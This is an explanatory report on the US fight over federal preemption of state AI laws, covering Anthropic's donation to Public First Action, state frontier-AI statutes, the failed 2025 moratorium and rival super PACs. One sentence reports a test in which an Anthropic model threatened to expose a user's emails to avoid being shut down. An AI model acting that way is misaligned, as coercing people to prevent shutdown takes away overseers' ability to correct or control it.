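# Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action and the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

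## How federal law overrides state law, and how companies fund political causes

On 12 February 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, an advocacy nonprofit led jointly by Republican and Democratic strategists. Anthropic (2026) described the group as supporting a federal framework for AI while "opposing preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". That position conflicted with a proposed ten-year suspension of state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip the suspension from a budget bill, and House Republicans then failed to attach it to a defence bill, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. The group's position also conflicted with President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty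 state ones.

### Preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" whatever a state's own laws provide. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for the Congressional Research Service (CRS, the research staff of Congress), describe express preemption and two kinds of implied preemption, known as field and conflict preemption:

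- In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation names the state laws it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, bars states from making rules on airlines' "rates, routes, or services".
- In field preemption, federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that courts infer Congress left the states no room. Nuclear safety is such a field.
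- In conflict preemption, nobody can obey both laws at once, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. If federal law forbade the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbade the sale of those with less than 8%, the state law would give way.

The AI proposals in Congress have mostly used express preemption, so their effect on state law depends on their exact wording. A clause that displaces state rules "covering" a subject is fairly narrow, because it applies only when federal rules "substantially subsume" that subject. A clause against state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones is broader and displaces a state rule even where a company could comply with both. Such a clause displaced a set of California slaughterhouse regulations. State rules that match the federal ones generally survive this kind of clause, and a state may let injured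 people sue for damages under those rules.

What a federal law overrides also depends on the noun it uses. The Supreme Court has read "requirements" to include the duties that judges enforce in ordinary injury lawsuits, but it read "a law or regulation" in a boat-safety statute as allowing those lawsuits. The wording of a federal AI bill could therefore determine whether it overrides only state statutes or also protects AI companies from such lawsuits.

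Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety. Adkins and colleagues found that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed about whether it applies to express preemption clauses. Field preemption also has limits. California was allowed to block new nuclear plants until it was satisfied about waste storage, because its concern was economic, while the preempted field was safety.

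### Moratorium, ceiling, floor and savings clause

A moratorium is a federal ban on passing or enforcing state AI laws for a fixed period, with or without federal rules in their place. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that the 2025 version would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) points out that the moratorium would not have replaced those laws with anything. A later version exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning those that treat AI like any other technology.

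The 1978 airline statute is one precedent for preemption that simply deregulates. Bullock objects to the breadth of the moratorium. The 1978 act left states free to license pilots, zone the land around airports and decide who pays for damaged luggage, and Congress would not have considered a ban on all state laws "regulating airplanes."

In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed how Congress handled earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, and found that it does not typically override state law without supplying a federal rule. They also argue that it lacks the power to do so, because they read the Supreme Court's decisions as letting Congress bar states from legislating in a field only if it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there. A contributor to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale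 Journal on Regulation*, thinks Congress does have the power to pass broad preemption without a federal standard, but that doing so would be a bad idea. The 2025 moratorium never became law, so no court had to choose between the two readings.

When Congress writes a rule, it can make that rule a ceiling or a floor. Ceiling preemption bars states from setting stricter rules than the federal one, while floor preemption overrides weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in force. The federal statute on electronic payments is a floor because it preserves any state law that gives consumers greater protection. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants federal AI law to work the same way.

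A federal ceiling on state rules can be low or high. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that when Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress responded within a month of the law taking effect by barring all such state laws and substituting a far weaker federal standard. For nutrition labels, Congress had earlier set tough national rules that states could enforce but not change. Public First Action's condition about "stronger safeguards" makes sense only because Congress can also preempt state laws with strong rules like these.

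A savings clause lists the kinds of state law that a preemption clause does not override. For example, a bill might preempt state AI laws in general but exempt those on child safety or fraud.

An example with invented figures shows how much these forms differ. Suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and a bill in Congress would set a deadline of 15 days. A developer discovers an incident at noon on 1 March.

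| Form of the federal bill | The state's 72-hour rule | When the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, no federal reporting rule | Unenforceable until the moratorium ends | No deadline while the moratorium lasts |
| Moratorium plus the 15-day rule | Unenforceable until the moratorium ends | 16 March, to the federal government |
| Ceiling of 15 days | Unenforceable as long as the federal law stands | 16 March, to the federal government |
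| Floor of 15 days | Stands, because it is stricter | 4 March to the state, 16 March to the federal government |

In the two middle rows, the developer has the same deadline, but the state has different options. Under most ceilings, the state could adopt the 15-day rule as state law and enforce it. Under a moratorium, it could have no AI reporting law at all until the moratorium ended, when the 72-hour rule could come back. A floor would also cut the deadline to 15 days in a neighbouring state that allowed 30.

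A savings clause that exempts child-safety laws from preemption would not protect the 72-hour rule. A clause that exempts generally applicable laws would not protect it either, because the rule applies specifically to AI.

If the bill had no preemption clause, the state rule would probably survive, because a developer that reports within 72 hours satisfies both laws. To block the state rule, a developer would have to persuade a court that Congress chose 15 days on purpose, to guarantee companies time to investigate. Such arguments sometimes win. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without a driver's airbag because federal regulators had meant to leave carmakers a choice of restraints. The statute had a savings clause preserving liability under common law. The Court held that, because of this clause, the suit was not expressly preempted, but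 that it was still preempted by implication.

### The nonprofit and the super PAC

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of tax-exempt "social welfare" organisation named after its section of the tax code. The IRS, the federal tax authority, lets these groups lobby as their primary activity if the legislation is relevant to their purpose. They may also support or oppose candidates, as long as that is not their primary activity.

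No one has set a numerical threshold for "primary." The law firm Steptoe reports that the IRS has in the past indicated a limit of 50% of a group's total activities, and that others suggest 30% or 40%. In September 2025 a federal court in Washington held the IRS's standard unconstitutionally vague, but the ruling applies to only one group. The IRS is unlikely to issue a clearer standard soon. Chung (2025) notes in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, another CRS report, that Congress has used spending bills to stop the agency from writing new rules on the question.

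A 501(c)(4) must file a public annual return that names every political organisation it paid and gives the amounts. The return must also give the size of each substantial gift the group received, generally $5,000 or more in a year, but under IRS regulations in place since 2020 it does not have to name the donors. The group keeps those names in its own records, which the IRS can ask to see. Outsiders therefore usually cannot learn where the group's money came from, and the public knows about Anthropic's gift because Anthropic announced it.

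A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision permitted unlimited corporate and union spending on elections and a related appeals court ruling made these committees possible. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers the rules. According to its *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, super PACs may accept any amount from individuals, corporations and unions, but nothing from foreign nationals, federal contractors or national banks.

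Super PACs may not give money to candidates, so they spend it on independent expenditures. The FEC's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* defines these as spending "expressly advocating the election or defeat of clearly identified federal candidates", without the cooperation of any candidate, campaign or party. An advertisement that tells people to vote for Smith qualifies, but one that urges Smith to support a bill typically does not, so a 501(c)(4) has a good deal of room to run policy advertising during an election year.

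In exchange for these freedoms, a super PAC must name every donor who gives more than $200 in a calendar year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC called Public First in May 2026, and his name appeared in its FEC filings in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future, the rival super PAC that favours light regulation and a single national standard, must also disclose its donors.

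### From one to the other

A 501(c)(4) can legally fund a super PAC. In 2010 the FEC allowed the Club for Growth, a 501(c)(4), to sponsor a super PAC and pay to set it up, run it and raise funds for it, according to a law firm's note, *FEC Permits Unlimited Contributions to Independent Expenditure-Only PACs* (2010). A nonprofit can also donate to a super PAC directly. The super PAC then reports the nonprofit as its donor, and the people or companies who funded the nonprofit may never appear. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* identifies this gap in the disclosure rules, and campaigners call the result "dark money".

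Public First Action has three affiliated super PACs: Public First, the Republican-leaning Defending Our Values and the Democratic-leaning Jobs and Democracy. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the three had disclosed $3.48 million in spending, but that FEC filings showed only one payment to them from the nonprofit, $50,000 to Defending Our Values. Transformer expected the next quarterly filings to show more.

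A donor can require that its gift not be spent on elections. Anthropic says it set such a condition, under which its money "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" for public office.

 

Such a condition has legal weight because federal contractors may not fund super PACs, and a gift that reached one through a nonprofit would be hard to detect. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* raised that possibility about Anthropic and Public First before the gift. It also noted that the penalties are light, citing the FEC's $56,000 fine against one contractor, the Hamilton Company, over a $300,000 donation to a super PAC in the 2020 election cycle.

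People usually doubt such conditions because money is interchangeable. For example, a nonprofit might have $10 million in unrestricted funds and plan to spend $8 million on public education and give $2 million to super PACs (these figures are also invented). A donor then gives it $4 million for education only. The nonprofit can spend that gift on education and move $4 million of its own money from education to super PACs. Education still gets $8 million, but super PACs now get $6 million instead of $2 million, even though the nonprofit has honoured the condition.

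Under the tax rules, a gift that is not spent on elections can still let a group spend more of its other donors' money on them. If campaign work has to stay below roughly half of a group's spending, the nonprofit could have sent super PACs at most about $5 million before the gift and about $7 million after it.

However, a group can only shift money that it was already going to spend on the restricted purpose. If the nonprofit had planned to spend only $1 million on education, the $4 million gift would have freed that $1 million and paid for $3 million of additional education. How much a condition achieves therefore depends on the rest of the recipient's budget, and Public First Action's is mostly hidden. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic had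 given $20 million of that. The other $60 million or so left plenty of room to shift money, but whether the group did so is unknown.

Critics have mostly objected to the secrecy. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* accepts that it may not be vital for a nonprofit doing policy work to name its donors, but objects when the same nonprofit passes money to super PACs. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) is more critical, and lists Anthropic among the AI donors making "an open effort to elect candidates" who share their policy preferences. The nonprofit's tax return will not settle the dispute, because the group must report whether a payment to a political organisation came from its own funds or from contributions it passed directly on, but not who made those contributions.

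## State AI laws and the failed attempts in Congress to suspend them, 2025

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, but four state laws matter most to the fight over preemption. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 concerns everyday decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 concern disasters that the most capable AI models might help cause. When House Republicans proposed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025, only the Colorado act was law.

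### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" about someone or play a substantial part in one. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a decision is consequential if it significantly affects whether, or on what terms, a person gets education, work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal help or an essential government service. A chatbot that only answers questions generally falls outside the act if its terms of use forbid discriminatory or harmful content, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

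The act sets no threshold of computing power or revenue. It applies to anyone doing business in Colorado who develops or uses such a system, so a bank that buys a credit-scoring tool has duties, as does the firm that built it. Developers and users must both take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer is presumed to have taken reasonable care if it takes certain steps, such as giving its customers specified information about the system. The state can still try to prove otherwise.

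Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation under Colorado's consumer protection law. These duties were originally due to start on 1 February 2026, but the legislature rewrote the act that year.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the law's duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

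SB 53 deals with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
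- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A hiring tool that turned away thousands of qualified women would therefore be a matter for the Colorado act and not for SB 53.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

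All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers may not punish safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public.

California lets each company set its own standard for how safe a model must be, and the state can penalise the company for breaking that standard or making misleading statements about it. A company could comply with the law by adopting a weak framework, and could weaken a strong one if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. For a company like Anthropic, the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory.

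The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that category. The penalty clause does not apply to smaller frontier developers.

SB 53 also lets the state allow companies to follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. The law preempts any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

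### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. One of its authors, the state assembly member Alex Bores, later ran for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December, eight days after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she had already agreed on changes with the legislature when she signed it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed those changes on 27 March 2026 and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

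The changes brought the act much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced the original bill's definition of large developers, which was based on computing power, with California's $500 million revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, where the original bill allowed $10 million, and the limit for repeat violations is $3 million instead of $30 million. The final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

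New York remains stricter in some respects. Companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the state is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Large developers will pay for the office. The department can write further rules, so the state's requirements could grow without another vote in the legislature.

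### Illinois, and Anthropic's support for the three laws

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The bill had passed the state House unanimously and the state Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law follows the California and New York model, with New York's penalties, and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

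The audits address the main weakness of California's approach, because an outsider will check whether the company follows its own framework. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standard to apply, the Springfield Business Journal reported.

Anthropic supported all three laws, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company helped pass them. In a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats, an Anthropic official said the company was the first AI lab to back the Illinois bill. OpenAI also supported that bill.

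| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Main companies covered | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205, as first passed | 17 May 2024 | 1 February 2026 | Developers and users of high-risk AI | $20,000 per violation |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
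| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The House moratorium

In May 2025, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put a moratorium on state AI laws into the committee's part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. It appeared in a section about using AI to modernise the government's computer systems. Tech Policy Press reported that an amendment to remove it failed in committee.

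Republicans on the committee argued that rules in 50 states would make effective federal rules too hard to develop, according to Government Technology's *House Republicans Push 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation*. This argument supports a pause while Congress writes a federal law, but the moratorium would have lasted ten years whether or not Congress wrote one.

Before the floor vote, House Republicans slightly narrowed the wording. The revised text, quoted by DLA Piper, applied to laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce". It also exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, but this would not have covered Colorado's act or the later frontier laws, which rely on civil penalties. The House passed the whole bill 215 to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

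### Amodei's argument

On 5 June, while the bill was before the Senate, Amodei argued against the moratorium in a guest essay for the New York Times. He objected mainly to its length, writing that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" and might change the world fundamentally within two years, while "in 10 years, all bets are off" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also described an internal test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to expose a user's private emails unless the user dropped a plan to shut it down.

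Amodei wanted Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead of freezing state law, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Developers of the most capable models would have to publish how they test for serious risks and what they do about them before release. Leading companies already published much of this, but Amodei worried that their incentives to do so might weaken as models became more powerful. He was open to such a federal standard replacing state laws. Anthropic's later donation to Public First Action supported much the same position.

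A year later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why he had asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules written that early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could use to write better-targeted rules later. By the time of the essay, he thought the risks had arrived and wanted binding regulation.

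There is little sign that the newspaper essay changed the outcome in the Senate. The Republicans who turned against the moratorium talked mostly about children, musicians, broadband and states' rights, and little about catastrophic risk.

### The Senate version and the broadband money

The Senate handled the budget bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass by simple majority but restricts it to spending and revenue. A plain ban on enforcing state laws would have been hard to fit into such a bill, so Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, made the moratorium a condition of federal funding. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding could not enforce their AI laws, according to Built In's *What Trump’s ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Means for AI Regulation*. The new money went through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment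 (BEAD) programme, a $42 billion federal fund for extending internet access.

The dispute was about how much money a state would lose by keeping its AI laws. If only the new $500 million was at stake, the average state would have lost less than $10 million, and California could easily have given that up. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the bill would hold the full $42 billion "hostage", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. If she was right, rural states that were counting on their broadband grants would have had little choice but to give up their laws.

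Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium, but at the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise. The compromise, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), shortened the pause to five years and applied it to states that received any of the new $500 million. It also had a savings clause for generally applicable laws, such as those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness, an issue that mattered to Tennessee's musicians.

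However, the savings clause protected these laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Cantwell argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that social media companies would call every child-safety law an undue burden. She predicted that companies such as Meta and TikTok would use the clause against lawsuits over addictive algorithms, and that states would have to prove their laws were not too burdensome. The text does not assign the burden of proof, but companies could have used its wording to argue that a law was too burdensome. Courts would then have had to decide case by case how much burden was too much.

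Cantwell also warned that the compromise would block state robocall laws, some of them decades old. This argument seems weaker to me than her point about the burden test, because it assumes that courts would treat old-fashioned automatic diallers as AI.

Cantwell's warning about the broadband money had firmer support in the amendment's text. If a state accepted any of the new funding and then enforced its AI laws, the Commerce Department could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, and the amendment did not limit this to the new money. Cantwell also argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could make states accept the new funding by refusing to approve their broadband plans unless they did.

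### The collapse of the compromise and the vote

The deal lasted about a day. Blackburn withdrew on the evening of 30 June, telling MeriTalk in a statement that the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". Cruz then told the Senate that the compromise had been "set to pass", that Trump had called it a terrific agreement, and that "outside interests" had killed it. He named China, California's governor Gavin Newsom and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten among the compromise's opponents. In explaining her decision on the floor, Blackburn instead cited governors, state legislators, attorneys general and members of the House.

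Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate hold a voice vote to adopt Blackburn's amendment, which struck the whole provision. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead. The amendment passed 99 to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The vote took place on 1 July, the date given in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), but the Congressional Record prints it under 30 June because the session ran through the night.

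The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, but senators were probably far more evenly divided over whether to suspend state AI laws. Cruz himself voted to strike it, hours after trying to pass a version of it. Once his compromise with Blackburn collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had nothing to gain by voting for a losing provision and holding up the president's bill. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it, though nobody can test that claim.

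### Why Republicans split

Many Republicans were defending their own states' laws. Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators felt their states "had valuable AI regulations in place" and also disliked the risk to broadband grants. Cantwell's list of threatened laws included a Utah requirement that businesses disclose their use of AI, a Montana law on election deepfakes, and privacy laws in Texas, Tennessee and Indiana that let people opt out of automated profiling.

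Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led a letter to Congress against the moratorium. Most Republican governors signed it, according to an Associated Press report on PBS. Cantwell's committee staff counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general who opposed the provision. After the vote, Sanders praised Blackburn for defending states' rights and wrote, "This is how you take on big tech!" Marjorie Taylor Greene, a House Republican from Georgia, had voted for the budget bill but said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium, which she opposed as a violation of states' rights.

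Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, was more concerned about the companies' power. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), a release from Blackburn's office, he defended the states as a restraint on what could be "the most powerful corporations in human history". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also opposed the moratorium.

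Republicans who supported suspending the state laws thought that AI was a national market and that Congress should set its rules. Ohio senator Bernie Moreno called federal control of interstate commerce "extraordinarily important" (Jackson, 2025, *‘Big Beautiful’ Bill Blocking US State-Based AI Regulations Passes House*). Cruz argued that state rules would slow the industry's growth and help China. He also accused left-wing groups of wanting to use Democratic states' laws to "mandate woke AI".

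This last argument is difficult for conservatives who favour states' rights. An AI company usually sells the same model everywhere, so rules made in California or New York can affect users in Texas. Crowell & Moring concluded in 2026 that California, New York and Illinois, all governed by Democrats, had together created "essentially a national framework". A Republican who wants to protect Tennessee's child-safety laws from Congress has to accept that California will keep its laws too.

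Blackburn argued that Congress had to pass its own rules before it could tell the states to stop regulating. She complained on the Senate floor that Congress had failed to pass online privacy rules or protections for performers' voices and likenesses, and that the states had done so instead. She was willing to override state law once Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as her Kids Online Safety Act. Blackburn and Amodei wanted different federal rules, but both objected to preempting state laws without federal rules to replace them.

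### The defence bill

In November 2025 House Republican leaders again sought to block state AI laws. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the majority leader, said they were looking to put a ban on enforcing the laws into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill. Congress passes it every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump endorsed the idea the next day and called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Scalise had not yet released any text, so it was unclear whether the measure would contain a federal standard.

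Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the proposal a "poison pill", an addition that could sink the whole bill. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that it had nothing to do with defence. He also noticed that neither John Thune, the Senate majority leader, nor Mike Johnson, the House speaker, had done much to promote it.

Republicans were again divided. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, called the plan a subsidy to Big Tech that would stop states from protecting children, and Sanders urged Congress to drop it. In late November, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the plan.

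The measure never reached a vote. The budget bill in the summer had needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but a defence bill needs 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. The defence bill's managers therefore needed Democratic votes, which they risked losing over AI, and they could not count on every Republican either. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for the measure and said Republican leaders would look for another bill to include it in.

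## Leading the Future, OpenAI and the case for a single national standard, from August 2025

OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the ten-year moratorium, Fortune (2025) reported. In late August 2025, less than two months after the Senate struck it, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a political network. Its leaders want Congress to set one national standard for AI, and they raise money to elect candidates who agree.

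### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent it against candidates who favoured regulation the industry disliked, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. Fairshake helped unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who was sceptical of crypto, and won almost every race it entered. According to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*, those wins probably also persuaded other politicians to go easy on the industry. A fund like this can influence most members of Congress without spending money on their races, because they can see what happened to Brown.

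Fairshake and Leading the Future also share people and donors. Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest donors. Josh Vlasto, a longtime Democratic operative who runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, was a Fairshake spokesman, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

AI may be a harder subject for this method than crypto was. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the rival Public First network, told NOTUS that AI is "a broad, general-purpose technology that everyone has a view on". He did not think money could win over the public on it. Carson had an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reached a similar conclusion in October 2026.

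Leading the Future is a super PAC and collects most of the network's disclosed money. It passes some of this on to two other super PACs: Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. In the first quarter of 2026 it gave each of them $5 million and sent $3 million to a state-level committee in Florida, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. This lets a candidate in a Democratic primary get help from a group that does not support Republicans, even though its main donors also fund the group that does.

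The network also has a 501(c)(4), Build American AI. In 2025 it and Leading the Future ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. In June 2026, after the watchdog group The Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed several anonymous accounts on X, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor it had hired was behind them.

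Vlasto told Axios that the network's goal is "a strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI" (*Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems*, 2026). NOTUS calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. The phrase could describe strict federal rules or very weak ones. The network's 2025 campaign, which asked for preemption, is better evidence of what it wanted at first.

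### Donors and totals

Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna, each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, together $50 million of the $50.3 million that the super PAC reported to the FEC for the year. The AI search company Perplexity also donated, but its gift that year can't have been more than the remaining amount of about $300,000. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to the affiliate Think Big, and a company belonging to Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the software firm Palantir, gave $250,000 to the affiliate American Mission.

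In the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future raised another $25 million, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. By June, Transformer counted $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and $25 million from the Brockmans together.

The network's own totals are much higher than the ones in its FEC filings:

| Total | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $125 million | Second half of 2025 | The network's own figure for all its super PACs and nonprofits |
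| $50.3 million | Second half of 2025 | Leading the Future's receipts in its FEC filing |
| More than $140 million | August 2025 to April 2026 | The network's own figure for all its groups |
| About $75 million | August 2025 to March 2026 | Leading the Future's receipts in its FEC filings |

At the end of 2025 the difference was almost $75 million, and the gifts from Conway and Lonsdale account for less than $1 million of it. The rest was presumably money that went straight to the nonprofit or that donors had promised but not yet paid. The network said it had $70 million in cash at the start of 2026, while its super PACs reported a combined $49.6 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). So the network held only about $20 million outside its super PACs. Unless the nonprofit had already spent a great deal, much of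 the $125 million had probably been promised but not yet paid.

In the autumn of 2026 Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the network a promised second $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. They also report that Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said Conway regretted giving money to the network. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million to spend in the last weeks before the November elections.

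### OpenAI and its president's donations

OpenAI says it has never given money to a super PAC. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which the company published on 1 June 2026, describes the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal and adds, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". OpenAI also said that it neither directed the network nor had visibility into its operations. The claim about donations is easy to check because super PACs must name their donors, and the $25 million in the filings came from the Brockmans.

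Outsiders cannot check the donors of the nonprofit, Build American AI, in the same way, and its director, Nathan Leamer, gave a different account. On 3 May 2026 he told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Vlasto and Moffatt rather than with him. Leading the Future replied that no group in the network had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Vlasto and Moffatt alone made its decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

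Leamer may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, whose money reached Build American AI through Leading the Future. Leamer's messages are better evidence that people inside the network thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's than that the company itself paid, for which they are weak evidence.

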